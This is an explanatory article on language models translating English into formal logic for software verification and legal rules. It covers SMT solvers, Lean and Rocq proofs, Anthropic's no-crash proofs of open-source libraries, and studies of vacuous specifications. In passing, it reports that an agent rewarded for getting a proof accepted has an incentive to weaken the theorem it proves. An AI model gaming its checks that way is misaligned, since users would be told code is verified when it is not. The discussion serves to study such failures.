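# Language models as translators into checkable logic for software verification and legal reasoning

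## From a written rule to a machine-checked answer

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary language into formal logic, in which every statement has an exact meaning and a program can work out which statements follow from others. Software companies describe in English what a program should do, and want to be certain that the program does it. Tax offices and benefits agencies apply written rules to people's circumstances, and want the answers to be right and open to inspection.

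Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read the English in both cases, but they make reasoning errors, and nothing in how they work rules those errors out. Programs that check logic reason dependably but can't read English. In autoformalization, the language model translates the English into logic, and a checker, which contains no neural network, decides what follows from the translation.

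The word "autoformalization" dates from 2018, when researchers used it for turning textbook mathematics into the languages of proof-checking programs. It has since spread to work on logic puzzles, and researchers in planning do much the same kind of translation without using the word. In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues reviewed 81 papers, found that nearly all of them used an informal definition, and proposed a general one. They define formalization as turning an expression of an informal language into a well-formed expression of a formal language that is equivalent in meaning by some stated criterion, and autoformalization as formalization done by a computer. The definition includes a criterion because formal languages usually express less than English does, so somebody has to decide which parts of the meaning must be preserved.

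### A discount policy from start to finish

Suppose a shop has this policy: "Customers who have spent more than $500 this year are gold members. Gold members get 10 percent off." Dana has spent $620. Does Dana get the discount?

The source text is the policy. A language model translates its rules into logic, which it needs to do only once. For each customer, the model (or an ordinary database) then supplies the facts in the same vocabulary. The checker receives the rules, the facts and the question:

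```
Rule 1:    for every x, if Spent(x) > 500 then Gold(x)
Rule 2:    for every x, if Gold(x) then Discount(x)
Fact:      Spent(dana) = 620
Question:  Discount(dana)
```

What comes back is a verdict, which a template or a language model can put into English for Dana.

To reach the verdict, the checker has to establish whether the premises entail the conclusion, meaning that the conclusion is true in every conceivable situation where all the premises are true. There are far too many situations to go through one at a time, so checkers commonly test whether the premises and the *negated* conclusion are satisfiable, that is, whether they can all be true together. The premises entail the conclusion exactly when this combined set of statements is not satisfiable. *Propositional Logic*, a chapter of the guide to the solver Z3, states the same fact for a single formula, which is always true exactly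 when its negation has no solution.

So we add "not Discount(dana)" to the list and try to make every statement true. Since 620 is more than 500, Rule 1 forces Gold(dana). Rule 2 then forces Discount(dana), which contradicts the added statement. The statements cannot all be true, so the set is unsatisfiable and the discount follows.

Eli has spent $300. The premises don't imply that Eli gets the 10 percent discount, but they don't rule it out either, because neither rule excludes other ways to get one. The strict answer is therefore "unknown". Most people who read the policy would say that Eli gets no discount, since they take it to mean that *only* gold members get one. Whether the translator should include that "only" in the formula depends on what the shop meant, which can't be determined by logic.

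The test is also unreliable when the premises contradict one another. They are then unsatisfiable before anything is added, so every conclusion passes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from school algebra. Researchers gave a translation model a deliberately false step: if 3^x equals 5, then 3^(x+2) equals 51. (The correct value is 9 times 5, or 45.) The model declared x to be a natural number. Since no natural number makes 3^x equal 5, the premise could never hold, and the false step became provable. Checking that the premises are satisfiable by themselves catches this mistake.

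### Solvers, logic programs and proof assistants

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a set of constraints and looks for values that meet all of them. The theories cover such things as arithmetic and lists. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a slide deck on the Z3 solver, gives a toy problem with three rules for getting dressed: wear a tie or a shirt, wear no tie unless you wear a shirt, and don't wear both. Z3 returns "satisfiable" with a solution, a shirt and no tie. Given Dana's case with the negated conclusion, it would return "unsatisfiable". On hard problems, a solver may stop without finding an answer and return "unknown".

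A Prolog engine takes a query and a logic program, which is a list of facts and if-then rules. It works backward from the query. To establish Discount(dana), it finds Rule 2, which requires Gold(dana), and then Rule 1, which requires comparing two numbers. It returns yes or no, or names if the query is "who gets a discount?" Prolog treats whatever it cannot derive as false, so it returns no for Eli, whereas the SMT solver leaves the question open. This convention suits rules that are meant to be complete, as legal rules often are. In the 1980s, for example, researchers wrote much of the British Nationality Act as a Prolog program. The convention is riskier when the records have gaps, because Prolog then treats a purchase with a missing receipt as if it never happened.

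A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, takes in definitions, a statement and a proof of the statement, which a person or an AI has to find. It accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, and otherwise reports where the proof fails. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, stresses in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that users need to trust only the kernel, a few thousand lines of code that check every step, so it doesn't matter how unreliable the proof's author was. Slides from Lean (2026) list kernels that different people wrote in C++, Rust and Lean itself. The reasoning is that a disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug that neither would catch alone. Lean's kernel turned out to have a bug in 2026.

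### Specifications, and how a program can meet a bad one

In software verification, the model usually translates a requirement into a formal specification, a statement of what a program must guarantee, written in a language with exact semantics. The specification normally has a precondition, which must be true of the input, and a postcondition, which must be true of the output. Verifying the program means proving that every input that meets the precondition leads to an output that meets the postcondition. This is entailment again, with the precondition and the program's behavior as premises and the postcondition as the conclusion. Such a proof goes beyond testing because a test suite, as *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* points out, covers only a finite number of inputs.

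Sorting is the standard classroom example of how a specification goes wrong. Suppose someone specifies a program for sorting lists of numbers by writing, "The output must be in increasing order." In logic, this means that for any positions i and j in the output with i before j, the number at i must be no larger than the number at j.

A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies the postcondition for every input, because an empty list has no pair of numbers that could be out of order. A checker will correctly certify this program. A specification so weak that wrong programs also satisfy it is *vacuous*. Requiring the output to be as long as the input would not be enough to fix this one. *Another classic mis-specification*, a slide from a University of Washington course, shows a loop that overwrites the whole array with 1, 2, 3 and so on, which produces a sorted array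 of the right length.

What the specification lacks is any link between output and input. The usual repair requires the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning the same items, each occurring as many times as before:

```
For every list xs:
    sort(xs) is in increasing order, and
    sort(xs) is a permutation of xs
```

*Specifications for a Sorting Program*, a section of a University of Texas textbook, tries this out on the input (7, 7, 2, 3, 6) and the output (2, 3, 5, 6, 7). The output is in order, but it fails because one 7 is missing and a 5 has been added. Even the repaired specification may not be what the customer wanted. If the items are phone-book entries sorted by surname, the customer may expect the Smiths to stay in their original order, which the two lines above do not require.

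The specification improved only after someone thought of each of these bad programs. A careless author leaves such gaps by accident, but an AI system may have a reason to leave them. Tolmach and Klaus note that an agent rewarded for getting a proof accepted has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving.

De Moura's essay includes a specification for real software. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organization that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean and prove a theorem about it. The precondition is that the data is smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes. The postcondition is that compressing the data at any compression level and then decompressing it returns exactly the original. Claude chose the size limit to make the proof work; it doesn't come from zlib. The theorem does not require the compressed file to be smaller than the original.

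De Moura also describes a shortcut for when a good postcondition is hard to write. A slow but obviously correct program can serve as the specification, and the AI then has to prove that its fast program always gives the same result. Someone still has to read the slow program and judge that it is correct.

### What a verdict is worth

Such a pipeline guarantees that its verdict follows from the source text only if the translation is faithful and the checker is correct. A translation is faithful if its formal meaning matches what the text, or its author, meant. A proof settles only whether a program meets its specification. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, treats whether the specification is the one anybody wanted as an entirely separate question.

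Error can enter through the rules, the facts or the checker. In the shop, a model might translate "more than $500" as "at least $500". The mistake affects only customers who have spent exactly $500, so it could go unnoticed through thousands of correct answers. Or the rules might be correct, but the $620 might include a $150 coat that Dana has since returned. Software can have wrong facts too. When a language model reads a program and writes a description of it for the proof assistant, the proof is about the description, and Tolmach and Klaus warn that the description can omit an error path and the proof can still succeed. Bugs in the checker are probably the rarest of these errors, but a single one can undermine many verdicts.

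Errors in the rules are especially hard to find because a wrong formula can give the right answer. If the model had written "more than $50", Dana would still get the discount, and anyone who compared only verdicts would miss the error. Most researchers still measure translation into logic by comparing verdicts, according to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), because writing correct formulas to compare against requires expensive experts.

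Reading the formulas is better, but the symbol names can mislead. Gold(x) looks as if it means "x is a gold member", but the name is only a hint to the human reader, and the checker would treat P(x) the same way. Brunello and colleagues therefore define a full translation as the formula together with its vocabulary, a label stating in English what each symbol means, and any background assumptions. Given all of these, the formula should hold if and only if the original sentence is true.

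The choice of vocabulary limits which questions the formal text can answer. A translator can formalize their sentence "Every student passed some exam" with a relation between students and exams, or with a single property, PassedSomeExam. Both are defensible, but the single property leaves out the exams, so nobody can later ask *which* exam a student passed. The shop has the same problem if Gold(x) doesn't include a year and a customer has last year's status.

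Mensfelt and colleagues think that a fully formal and automatic check of faithfulness "appears impossible even in principle", because the intended meaning of an English sentence is not itself a formal object. This seems right, though partial checks and careful human readers can still help.

### From Logic-LM to cheap proofs

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) tested an early version of the whole pipeline on logic puzzles and exam questions. A language model translated the problem, a solver worked out the answer, and an interpreter put the answer back into English. When the solver rejected a formula, the model received the error message and tried again. On a set of puzzles written by experts, these retries raised the share of GPT-4's translations that ran from 79.9 to 85.8 percent, while accuracy among those that ran fell from 80.4 to 79.9 percent. The error messages helped the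 model write valid formulas, though not necessarily correct ones.

Language models have since become much better at reasoning unaided. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) compared 2025 models such as GPT-5 with and without a solver. On the older puzzle sets, the solver typically added less than one percentage point. It helped more on long chains of reasoning. At 14 to 17 steps, the solver pipeline kept 76.7 percent of its accuracy, while the models alone kept 62.2 percent. Among models good enough to write valid logic, most remaining errors were errors of meaning. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap further, so accuracy on puzzles is no longer much of a reason to add a checker. A better reason is that other people can read the formulas, dispute them and rerun the check.

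For most software, proving the code correct used to cost more than living with the bugs. In *Prediction* (December 8, 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued that AI was about to change that. His example of the effort involved is seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Language models were getting good at writing proofs, and Kleppmann considered the task ideal for them because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again. He also expected AI-written code to need proofs, because people would rather not review all of it by hand. The hard part would then be making sure that the specification describes the properties people care about.

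A year later, the part about cost looks right. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, describes a surge of interest among engineers and names AI coding as the main driver. In October, Anthropic published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), with proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that verification has gone mainstream but wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they proved and list what they had to trust. Keles writes that readers used to assume verified properties weren't trivial, because researchers staked their reputations on such work and their peers reviewed it at length. AI now produces so many proofs that this vetting is under strain.

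It is less clear how hard the specification will be to write. Kleppmann expected this to be "vastly easier and quicker" than writing a proof by hand, but Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, say that seL4 needed years of expert work on the specification before any proof mattered. Kleppmann also thought that AI could help by translating between English and the formal language. Subtleties might be lost in translation, but this seemed to him "a manageable risk". His post gives no figures for that risk, and such figures are hard to obtain. In *VeriEquivBench*, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) identify the difficulty of judging a specification's quality as the bottleneck for verified code generation.

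## Proving that 123 open-source libraries do not crash

One way to avoid writing a difficult specification is to prove only that a program doesn't crash. This needs almost no specification, because users want it of any program, whatever its purpose. In October 2026, Anthropic and a startup called Theorem reported that Claude had proved, under stated conditions, that code from 123 open-source libraries does not crash. Nobody had to describe in logic what each library does, because the project reused the libraries' existing tests.

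The errors that cause crashes, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, often also let an attacker take over a computer. Anthropic says it took on the project because AI can now easily find and exploit such errors, so the usual defenses are no longer enough.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

The tests came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzz test runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks only for crashes, so nobody has to specify the correct outputs. The fuzzer typically starts from a few sample files, changes some bytes at random, and keeps any variant that reaches code that no earlier input reached.

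A library is a collection of functions for other programs to use, so there is nothing to run until someone writes an entry point, a short function that takes any string of bytes and passes it to the library. For a library that reads XML files, it might look like this in C:

```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    Document *doc = parse_xml(data, size);
    if (doc != NULL) free_document(doc);
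    return 0;
}
```

This function parses the bytes, discards the result and returns. Developers usually have the compiler add checks that stop the program when it touches memory it shouldn't, because many such errors would otherwise go unnoticed. Some entry points also contain assertions, for instance that saving the parsed document and parsing it again gives the same document. If an assertion is false, the program stops and the fuzzer reports a crash.

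Whoever writes such a function expects it to return normally on every input, but a fuzzer can only try some of them. The project turned the expectation itself into a theorem. Going by EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem was roughly this:

```
For every input of less than 64 MB:
    the compiled program, run on that input in the modeled machine,
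    exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion
```

The number of possible inputs below that limit has more than 150 million digits, so a proof has to group them into a manageable number of cases instead of checking each one. Suppose a file format stores a name as one byte giving the length, n, followed by n characters, and the parser copies the characters into a block of 64 bytes. If the code rejects any n above 64, two cases are enough. Either n is above 64 and the parser reports an error, or n is at most 64 and the copy fits. If the programmer forgot the check, the proof would have to show that n is never above 64, which is impossible because a byte can be as large as 255. Trying to prove the code safe therefore exposes the bug, since a file with n above 64 would overflow the block.

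Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked each one against its theorem. The theorems differ only in the program they cover, so a person can read the shared part once. Developers had written the entry points for testing before anyone planned to prove anything about them, so Claude had little opportunity to make its task easier by weakening the statement.

An entry point can still be a poor specification. If it calls the parser with only the default settings, the theorem doesn't cover any others. The theorem also doesn't cover functions that no entry point calls, and a library may have hundreds of these. If an entry point returned immediately on every input, the theorem would be vacuous.

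### The modeled machine and the real one

The theorems are about compiled programs, the instructions a processor executes, rather than the C code that people wrote. Proving anything about such a program requires a formal model of the machine. The model describes how each instruction changes the processor's registers and memory, and how Linux responds when the program requests input or more memory.

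The security company Zellic also chose to verify machine code in a project of its own, and Leip (2026) explains why in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. A proof about C code assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly, but compilers have bugs. Machine instructions also follow simpler rules than programming languages do, and one model of them covers programs from any language and compiler. The proofs are much longer, but this matters less now that an AI writes them and no human needs to read them.

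Anthropic modeled a RISC-V processor, which has a comparatively simple set of instructions, but most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic's programs also contain a small C library called musl, whereas most Linux systems use glibc, which does elaborate setup before a program's own code begins. According to Leip, a plain C program executes about ten times as many distinct instructions in this phase with glibc on x86 as with musl on RISC-V. The function that checks whether two pieces of text are the same has 14 instructions in musl on RISC-V and 316 in the version that glibc selects for the x86 processor Zellic worked with.

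So Claude verified instructions that most computers don't run. The proofs are still good evidence about the C code, because most mistakes in it would cause trouble on either processor. But even a flawless proof for RISC-V can miss a mistake that causes trouble only on x86. For example, C compilers treat a character as a number from 0 to 255 on RISC-V Linux, but as a number from −128 to 127 on x86. If a parser uses each character of a file to look up an entry in a table of 256, every lookup on RISC-V falls inside the table. On x86, the byte 200 becomes −56, and the program reads whatever lies in memory before the table begins.

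The model is also simpler than a normal running system. Each program has a single thread, so the theorems don't cover what happens when two threads change the same data at once. Each program is statically linked, so it contains its own copy of all the library code it uses. Most installed programs load shared libraries when they start, and may get a different version from the one in the proof. The model gives the program a fixed memory budget. On a busy computer, a request for memory can fail, and C programs that don't check for this tend to crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds faulty hardware, which can break any program, to the list of exclusions.

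Zellic's project suggests how much work it takes to bring such proofs closer to ordinary computers. It began in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had produced a Lean proof that follows an x86 program containing glibc from launch to exit. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. The proof assumes one specific processor, a Linux kernel that never refuses the program memory, and no outside interference. It also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, and requires only runs that reach the program's own code to end in the specified way. This program, too, is single-threaded and statically linked, so the proof is closer to ordinary computers in its treatment of the processor and the C library, but not of threads or shared libraries.

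### 180 million lines of proof

OpenNET puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq, with some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. Keles gives a figure of a billion lines for the project, but the smaller total fits better with 239 programs at around 600,000 lines each. A 600,000-line proof of that program has about 33 lines per instruction and is three times as long as the entire seL4 proof, which took 20 person-years. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, and seL4's proof established far more than the absence of crashes. The comparison does show how much faster proof-writing has become, since Anthropic needed only a few weeks.

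Claude also found and wrote fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. It isn't surprising that fuzzing had left bugs to find. Anthropic regularly tests its models on about 7,000 entry points from roughly 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects to see how badly they can make the software fail. With one attempt at each, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 caused at least a basic crash at 150 to 175 entry points.

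The 239 entry points in the proof project amount to only about 3 percent of those 7,000, and they include only the successes. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is also publishing the specifications of further targets that Claude could not prove, along with the parts of the system that users have to trust. We therefore can't tell from the 239 how often an attempt succeeds, or whether the remaining libraries would be harder. I expect they would be, if only because people tend to start with whatever works.

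Where Claude had to change the code before the proof, the theorem covers only the changed code, so anyone who runs the old version still has the bug. A fix can also break something users need. The quickest way to stop a parser from crashing on an unusual file is to reject all unusual files, including valid ones. The theorem would then be true, but some users could no longer open their files. Nothing suggests that Claude did this, but a proof that the program doesn't crash would not reveal it.

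### Saying what a compressor should do

The absence of crashes is a *generic* property, since the same statement makes sense for any program. A *functional* property describes what a particular program should do. A decompressor that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy every theorem described so far.

The project included one functional proof about existing C code. OpenNET reports that Claude was also used to prove that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for the zlib format. Here somebody, or some model, has to turn English into logic. Parts of the standard make this easy. It requires the first two bytes of a file, read together as one number, to be a multiple of 31. If the bytes are a and b, the formula is

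```
(256 × a + b) mod 31 = 0
```

Zlib files commonly begin with the bytes 120 and 156, which give 30,876, or 31 times 996.

Other parts of the standard leave more to the translator. The file ends with a checksum, a number computed from the original data, and a decompressor must report an error if the checksum is wrong. But a program decompressing a long download may have passed most of the data to its user before it reaches the checksum. The standard does not specify what should happen to that data, so the translator must either choose one behavior or allow several in the formal version. The standard also does not require compression to make a file smaller or to finish quickly.

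RFC 1950 leaves the format of the compressed data to a second standard, RFC 1951. Senjak (2018) had already formalized RFC 1951 in Coq, as Rocq was then called, and proved that a compressor and decompressor written in Coq undo each other. Senjak describes the formalization of the standard as "well-tested". Testing is still useful in a proof assistant because no proof can show that a formula matches an English document.

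The requirement that decompression undo compression can be stated without referring to the standards. Kim Morrison had Claude prove this theorem for lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib from the previous section. Translating the requirement into logic is hardly harder than for crashes, because the correct output is just the original data. However, the theorem doesn't show that the program follows the zlib format. It would hold for a compressor and decompressor that both copy their input unchanged, or for a pair with matching mistakes, whose files no other program could open. It also covers decompression only for data that the compressor produced, and an attacker would send something else.

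Two bugs were later found in code that lean-zip's theorems do not cover. One was in the module that reads the headers of ZIP archives, whereas the theorems are about compression and decompression. The module reads a size from the header, which an attacker can set to any value, and requests that much memory without checking it. The other bug was in the C++ code that allocates memory for Lean programs, and it could let a program write past the end of a block. Every proof about a Lean program assumes that this C++ code is correct. Given an entry point that opens archives, Anthropic's approach would have had to deal with both bugs, because both pieces of code are in the compiled program. However, it would have accepted a version of lean-zip that scrambled every file without crashing, because it proves only the absence of crashes.

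Some software has no standard to translate. Python's behavior is largely defined by CPython, the program most people use to run it. As part of the same work, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python in Rust, and a proof that it follows a formal description of CPython's behavior. According to OpenNET, the project checked the description itself by running more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs through both interpreters, and the results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases. The remaining cases, around 850 if the percentage is exact, were known oddities. The test is clever because, if the proof holds, the new interpreter does whatever the description requires, so any disagreement with CPython reveals a difference between the description and CPython. However, random programs may not resemble the ones people write, and the method works only when there is already a program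 to compare with.

Security properties need more human judgment. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved several such properties for the reference implementation of the Signal messaging app's protocol. One is forward secrecy, which means roughly that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. These proofs are also about compiled code, but for ARM processors. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then produced about 6.5 million lines of proof.

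The results depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine model that have to be trusted because nobody has proved them. That is a small fraction of the proof, but it's a lot to read carefully. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the agents verified a test program for one-to-one Signal conversations, not the whole library.

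### Do such proofs show that code is correct?

Three weeks before Anthropic's announcement, Tolmach and Klaus, of the company Runtime Verification, argued that AI-written proofs are very good at finding bugs but don't yet answer the question "is this code correct?" They were responding to a different project, in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had asked Claude to formalize one of the company's software toolkits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but they object that when a language model writes the formal model of the program, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the first two, the proof can succeed even if either of them is wrong.

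There is good evidence that formal models of programs go wrong. Researchers on the SysMoBench benchmark asked Claude for a formal model of part of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft algorithm to keep copies of its data on several computers. Claude returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Leading AI systems scored nearly 100 percent for the syntax of their formal models, but only about 46 percent for agreement with the actual code.

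This part of the objection mostly doesn't apply to Anthropic's project, because a compiler, rather than a language model, translated the libraries into the instructions that the proofs are about. This is close to what Tolmach and Klaus recommend, a mechanical connection between the code and the object of the proof. The proofs still depend on a model of the processor and Linux, which Keles considers a huge amount to trust. Both parts need checking by other means, but all 239 theorems share one model, so effort spent on it carries over to the next library. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running a model and the original on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. The same test could compare this model with a real RISC-V chip.

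A proof about a model can also be connected to the program later. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about the rules a blockchain uses to make sure accounts can pay their fees. The team started from a design document, before the software existed, and found a bug in the design within weeks. At that stage the proof covered only a model, but the team later proved that the C++ function that carries out the checks is equivalent to the model. Starting with a proof about a model is therefore acceptable, as long as nobody presents it as a proof about the program before that equivalence is proved.

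The other part of the objection, that the specification may not be what people want, barely applies to the crash theorems. People do want their libraries not to crash, and the statement is short enough to check. But not crashing is a weaker property than correctness, which Tolmach and Klaus asked about, and for nearly all of the 123 libraries the project doesn't try to prove correctness. Where it does, as with zlib, anyone who wants to rely on the result has to read the formal version of RFC 1950 next to the English one and decide whether the two match.

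## Programs written together with their own specifications

The libraries that Anthropic verified came with fuzz tests, and zlib has a public standard. A program that a language model has just written comes with only a request in English, so the model often writes the specification and the proof as well. The verifier confirms that the program meets the specification, and the user is told that the program is "verified", though they may never read the specification.

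*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) splits this claim into three questions: whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the proof refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures what the user asked for. Many published evaluations cover only the first question.

### Two verified programs that always return zero

The paper illustrates the last two questions with a program that should return the largest number in a list. The language is Dafny, which combines code with specifications and leaves most of the proving to an SMT solver. The first example goes roughly like this:

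```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result in nums &&
  forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= result
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

MaxCorrect is a good definition of a maximum because it requires the result to be in the list and no item to be larger. But the method below it doesn't use MaxCorrect. The method has no postcondition, which in Dafny would follow the word "ensures", so Dafny only checks basic properties, such as whether the method finishes. Dafny accepts the program even though it returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

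Adding the line "ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)" would make Dafny reject the method. (A correct method would then also need a precondition that the list isn't empty, because an empty list has no largest number.)

In the second example, the method has its postcondition, but the definition is poor:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
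  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The proof now refers to the specification, but the specification requires only that the result isn't negative, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. A sorting specification that accepts an empty output is vacuous in the same way. The first specification is also too strict, because for the list −5, −3 it rules out the right answer, −3.

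### 1,625 accepted programs, 86 with a postcondition

To measure how often proofs leave out the specification, Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt a pipeline that other researchers published in 2025. In it, a model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler turns it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises, which gave 1,640 samples.

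Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 5.3 percent had any postcondition, and 1.9 percent, or about 30 programs, had one that used a definition from the specification file. On two other sets of coding problems, with 12,830 attempts in total, 2.7 and 2.3 percent of accepted programs had a postcondition that used such a definition.

Claude's programs passed HumanEval's own tests in 92.6 percent of samples, but the proofs were almost unrelated to whether the programs were correct.

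The most likely reason is the prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied word for word from the 2025 work. Its worked example has no postcondition, only some expected results that Dafny assumes are correct during verification and tests only when the program runs. Claude followed the example. Since the prompt didn't ask for postconditions, the experiment provides little evidence of how well Claude can write them. It does show that a pipeline can reach 99.1 percent acceptance while proving almost nothing about what its programs compute.

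The check behind the 1.9 percent figure is also stricter than it looks, because it only searches the postcondition for a name from the specification file. For a program that should double its input, "ensures result == 2 * x" is a complete specification but fails the check. However, the check would also accept a named definition that is true of everything. The more reliable finding is that 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all.

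Oddly, the programs with a postcondition passed HumanEval's tests less often than those without one, 80.2 against 94.2 percent. Perhaps Claude tended to add postconditions on harder problems. The study can't show whether this explains the gap, because Claude chose when to write them.

### Verified programs that fail their tests

Vempaty and colleagues also have their own pipeline, VCG, in which one agent writes the specification and others write the program and the proof. In an early audit, about 27 percent of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the name check. The team then built the check into the pipeline, so every verified component VCG now delivers has a postcondition that uses a definition from the specification.

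VCG produced Rust programs, which were then run on tests the agents had not seen. Of the 1,080 fully verified programs for simple exercises, 124 (11.48 percent) failed. Of the 1,545 verified programs for problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practice for job interviews, 229 (14.82 percent) failed.

All of these programs had accepted proofs, so a bad specification is the most obvious explanation for the failures. An error in the translation from Dafny to Rust or a faulty test could also have caused them. Vempaty and colleagues did not trace the individual failures, so the two percentages are best read as upper limits on how often a bad specification let a program pass verification despite an error that the tests caught.

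A correct program passes every test even if its specification is vacuous, because the tests don't check the specification. Test failures therefore don't put an upper limit on how many specifications are bad.

### Running a specification on wrong answers

A postcondition describes a relation between input and output, so it is possible to test it without any program. Take an input, pair it with an output, and work out whether the postcondition is true of the pair. It should be true of right outputs and false of wrong ones. For the list 5, 3, 7, three candidate definitions of the maximum give these results:

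| Output | Right answer? | Result is not negative | No item is larger | No item is larger, and result is in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | yes | true | true | true |
| 0 | no | true | false | false |
| 9 | no | true | true | false |

The wrong output 0 reveals the flaw in the first definition, but a different wrong output, 9, is needed to reveal the flaw in the second. Testing a definition against one or two wrong outputs is therefore not enough.

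*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) does this on a large scale, with 1,006 problems from programming contests and LeetCode, each with a specification, a Rust program and a proof. A tool, Post2Exe, converts a postcondition into a small program that runs the test. To get plausible wrong outputs, the team had a language model write five subtly broken versions of each correct program and used another tool to make mechanical changes, such as swapping one operator for another. They also altered correct outputs directly, for example by adding 1. The typical problem has about 2,600 wrong outputs.

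Experts had reviewed the specifications, but Post2Exe found that 60 of the 854 it could convert were too weak. In one problem, the program must return the first and last position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number isn't there. The specification did not require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it allowed the answer −9, −8.

The other 152 postconditions contain claims that Post2Exe can't run, such as one about infinitely many values. Two experts read each of these postconditions and found 13 that were too weak. Hard problems, where mistakes are probably most likely, are overrepresented in this group, so the automatic test is least often available for them.

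Human reviewers can miss such gaps too. In a problem about using up tomato and cheese slices exactly, the program should return two numbers if there is a solution and an empty list if there isn't. The specification said that a solution exists if the result has two entries. It should have said "if and only if", because the weaker condition allowed an empty list even when there was a solution. The two reviewers at first disagreed about whether anything was wrong.

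Vempaty and colleagues also applied VeriContest's checks to VCG's specifications for the 1,316 LeetCode programs that had a complete proof and had passed the hidden tests. The checks are strict, since they require the precondition to be equivalent to the benchmark's own, and only 535 of the specifications, or 40.7 percent, passed.

Post2Exe relies on a correct program to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Someone who asks a model for a new program doesn't have a correct version yet, but can usually supply a few examples of correct output. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), a study of 110 Dafny programs, suggests that such examples help. In three attempts at one task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that was too weak, one that was too strong and one that was right. Dafny verified the code against all three, but test cases showed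 that the first two were wrong.

### Preconditions that leave out valid inputs

A specification can also be too weak because it covers too few inputs. If the method for finding the largest number has a precondition that the list contains exactly one item, it can return that item and satisfy even the good version of MaxCorrect. The proof is valid, but it doesn't cover a list of two items.

Real examples are less blatant. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 189 programming tasks in Lean. One task is to return the k most frequent numbers in a list, where k can be at most the number of distinct values. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a precondition requiring k to be *less than* that number. For a list containing only a 5, this rules out k = 1, the obvious request. The paper also illustrates the problem with a function that removes the item at position k, counting from 0. The precondition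 should be that k is less than the length of the list. If it instead requires k to be less than the length minus one, the specification no longer guarantees that the function will remove the last item.

Mistakes like these matter because the verifier doesn't check the excluded inputs, which users will still enter. These inputs are edge cases, where programs tend to have bugs.

For another task, o4-mini went to the opposite extreme and wrote a precondition that is always true, although the task's input lists contain no repeated numbers. This mistake is safer for the user because it requires the program to handle more inputs than necessary. A correct program may therefore fail verification, but the precondition doesn't let an incorrect one pass.

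### Specifications that copy the code's bug

If a model can see the program while it writes the specification, the specification may describe what the program does instead of what it should do. The verifier will then accept the program even if it has a bug.

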